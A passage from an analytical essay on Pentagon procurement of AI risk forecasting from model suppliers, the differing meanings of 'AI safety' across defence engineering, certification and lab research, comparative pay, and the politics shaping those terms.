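Shortly after those cuts, the Pentagon started buying advice about risk from its AI model suppliers. Its July 2025 contracts with four AI companies include "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what might go wrong with their next models. The contracts refer to laboratories' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". They also provide for war-game exercises with company engineers and policy experts, and the Pentagon may give the companies test data and briefings on its missions, according to The Intercept.

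Khlaaf objects that companies reporting on their own products have a conflict of interest. In her view, laboratories have offered little evidence for their forecasts, which focus on risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or human extinction. She also doubts that companies whose models broke into other firms' networks are fit to design guardrails. She says that letting them settle "risk determinations with life-or-death consequences" subverts democratic processes, and she wants independent assessment.

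Part of this objection would apply to every defence supplier. A truck manufacturer also knows the most about how its brakes fail, and British rules require suppliers to write the safety argument themselves. The published contract language also does not let the laboratories accept risks on the Pentagon's behalf. But system safety uses a supplier's knowledge and has someone else check it. Khlaaf's objection is strong on this point because in 2025 the Pentagon bought more opinions from suppliers while employing fewer of the people who might have challenged them.

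"Risk" is also ambiguous in the contracts. One of their stated purposes is to avoid "strategic surprise", which usually means surprise by a rival country. A laboratory could satisfy that with a briefing on how an enemy might use AI to plan ambushes. A convoy's engineers would find it more useful to know that the laboratory's next model tends to ignore old mine reports. Both are forecasts of risk, but the second is more awkward for the laboratory to write because it describes a flaw in a product it is about to sell.

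### Three jobs

An advertisement for an "AI safety engineer" could attract people with almost no training in common, and they would start work on the convoy planner differently. A system-safety engineer would first ask where the mine reports come from. A certification specialist would ask which requirements apply and who has the authority to say they are met, while a laboratory researcher would ask for access to the model.

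| | Defence system-safety engineer | Certification specialist | Laboratory safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Finds hazards, keeps the log and prepares risks for an official to accept | Checks a design and its evidence against an authority's requirements | Tests models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, and develops safeguards |
| Typical background | An engineering degree and experience with standards such as MIL-STD-882E | An engineering degree and long experience with one kind of product | Machine learning research or programming, sometimes without an advanced degree |
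| Security clearance | Usually | For military products | Rarely, except for government work |
| A guide to pay | Median of $109,660 for US health and safety engineers in 2024 | Median of $134,830 for US aerospace engineers in 2024 | $555,000 plus equity for one senior post at OpenAI in 2025 |

The pay figures are not directly comparable. The two medians come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and cover wider occupations. OpenAI's figure comes from its December 2025 advertisement for a head of preparedness, who would run its work on dangerous capabilities, and most researchers earn less than that. Still, the main federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, so the best-paid engineer on it earned just over a third of OpenAI's offer, excluding any equity. Britain's AI Security Institute, which competes for the same researchers, was advertising salaries of up to about £145,000.

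The Pentagon has some room to pay more. In a January memo, Hegseth told Pentagon components to use special hiring and pay authorities for "AI talent" and gave them 60 days to produce hiring plans. A component could use these authorities to hire people who understand both hazard analysis and language models. It could also fill every post with people who build models, since they clearly count as AI talent and a safety engineer may have to argue that safety engineering counts too.

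Some people move between the two fields, but the evidence is limited to a handful of careers and doesn't show a trend. Khlaaf was a systems safety engineer at OpenAI before becoming chief scientist at the AI Now Institute. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, co-founded Public First, a political group that lobbies for AI safety regulation. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, but none of them was known as a safety specialist.

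OpenAI also promised to involve security-cleared safety and alignment researchers in its work for the Pentagon. The contract obtained by The Intercept provides for company engineers to help government staff use the system. These engineers may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. It is not publicly clear how many safety researchers will join them or whether any could stop a deployment. OpenAI's contract includes a blacked-out section on oversight, which the documents released for Google and xAI lack.

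If the planner invented a mine report, a researcher with security clearance could read the full classified exchange and work out whether the model had made an honest mistake. But an alignment researcher might not notice that the officer's map and the blocking software used the same database, so the army would still need someone whose job was to check for that.

### Words or interests?

Several of these outcomes were deliberate choices, which confusion over words explains poorly. Kyle knew that he was dropping bias and said so. Hegseth's decision to cut the test office did not depend on a definition of safety, and European governments chose to exclude military AI. They would probably have done the same things even if everyone involved had first agreed on definitions.

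OpenAI and Anthropic meant much the same thing by "safe" and had similar red lines, but they made different choices about a Pentagon contract. Sam Altman publicly backed Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon and announced OpenAI's own deal hours later, according to *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026).

Competition explains much of the pressure for speed. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay from the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that the race to adopt AI can "reduce institutional tolerance for deep evaluation". A general who fears falling behind China may understand exactly what a safety engineer means by a hazard and still decide there is no time to look for more hazards.

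Politics also shaped the names. Kyle wrote in a letter published by UK Parliament (2025) that the new title matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" when he renamed the American institute. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

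Companies that call for more safety have interests too. Anthropic partly funds Public First, according to The Intercept (2026), and Carson told the outlet that he was "not confident in the language at all" in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. The funding is relevant, but it doesn't settle whether Carson is right, because anyone can compare OpenAI's published clauses with its red lines and find the gap.

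Interests are only part of the explanation. The Navy and the Air Force repeat each other's tests because they have no shared standard of evidence, even though neither gains much from the repetition and both want engines that keep running. A common vocabulary would save them time and money, and would do the same for funders who want to know whether anyone is already paying for a kind of research.

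People who understand the ambiguity can also use it to get what they already want, as long as their audience does not notice it. A minister who prefers to spend less on testing can point to rising total spending on "AI safety". A company whose filters have passed an audit can truthfully call its model independently assessed and let the buyer assume that the assessment covered the buyer's problem.

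In 2027, reports from the auditors hired under the accord will provide a better test of how much harm the shared term does. The harm will be small if program managers use the reports only for hazards the auditors examined. But if someone cites a report on hacking and chemical weapons as evidence that a planner avoids mines, the mistake will benefit no one and could endanger drivers.
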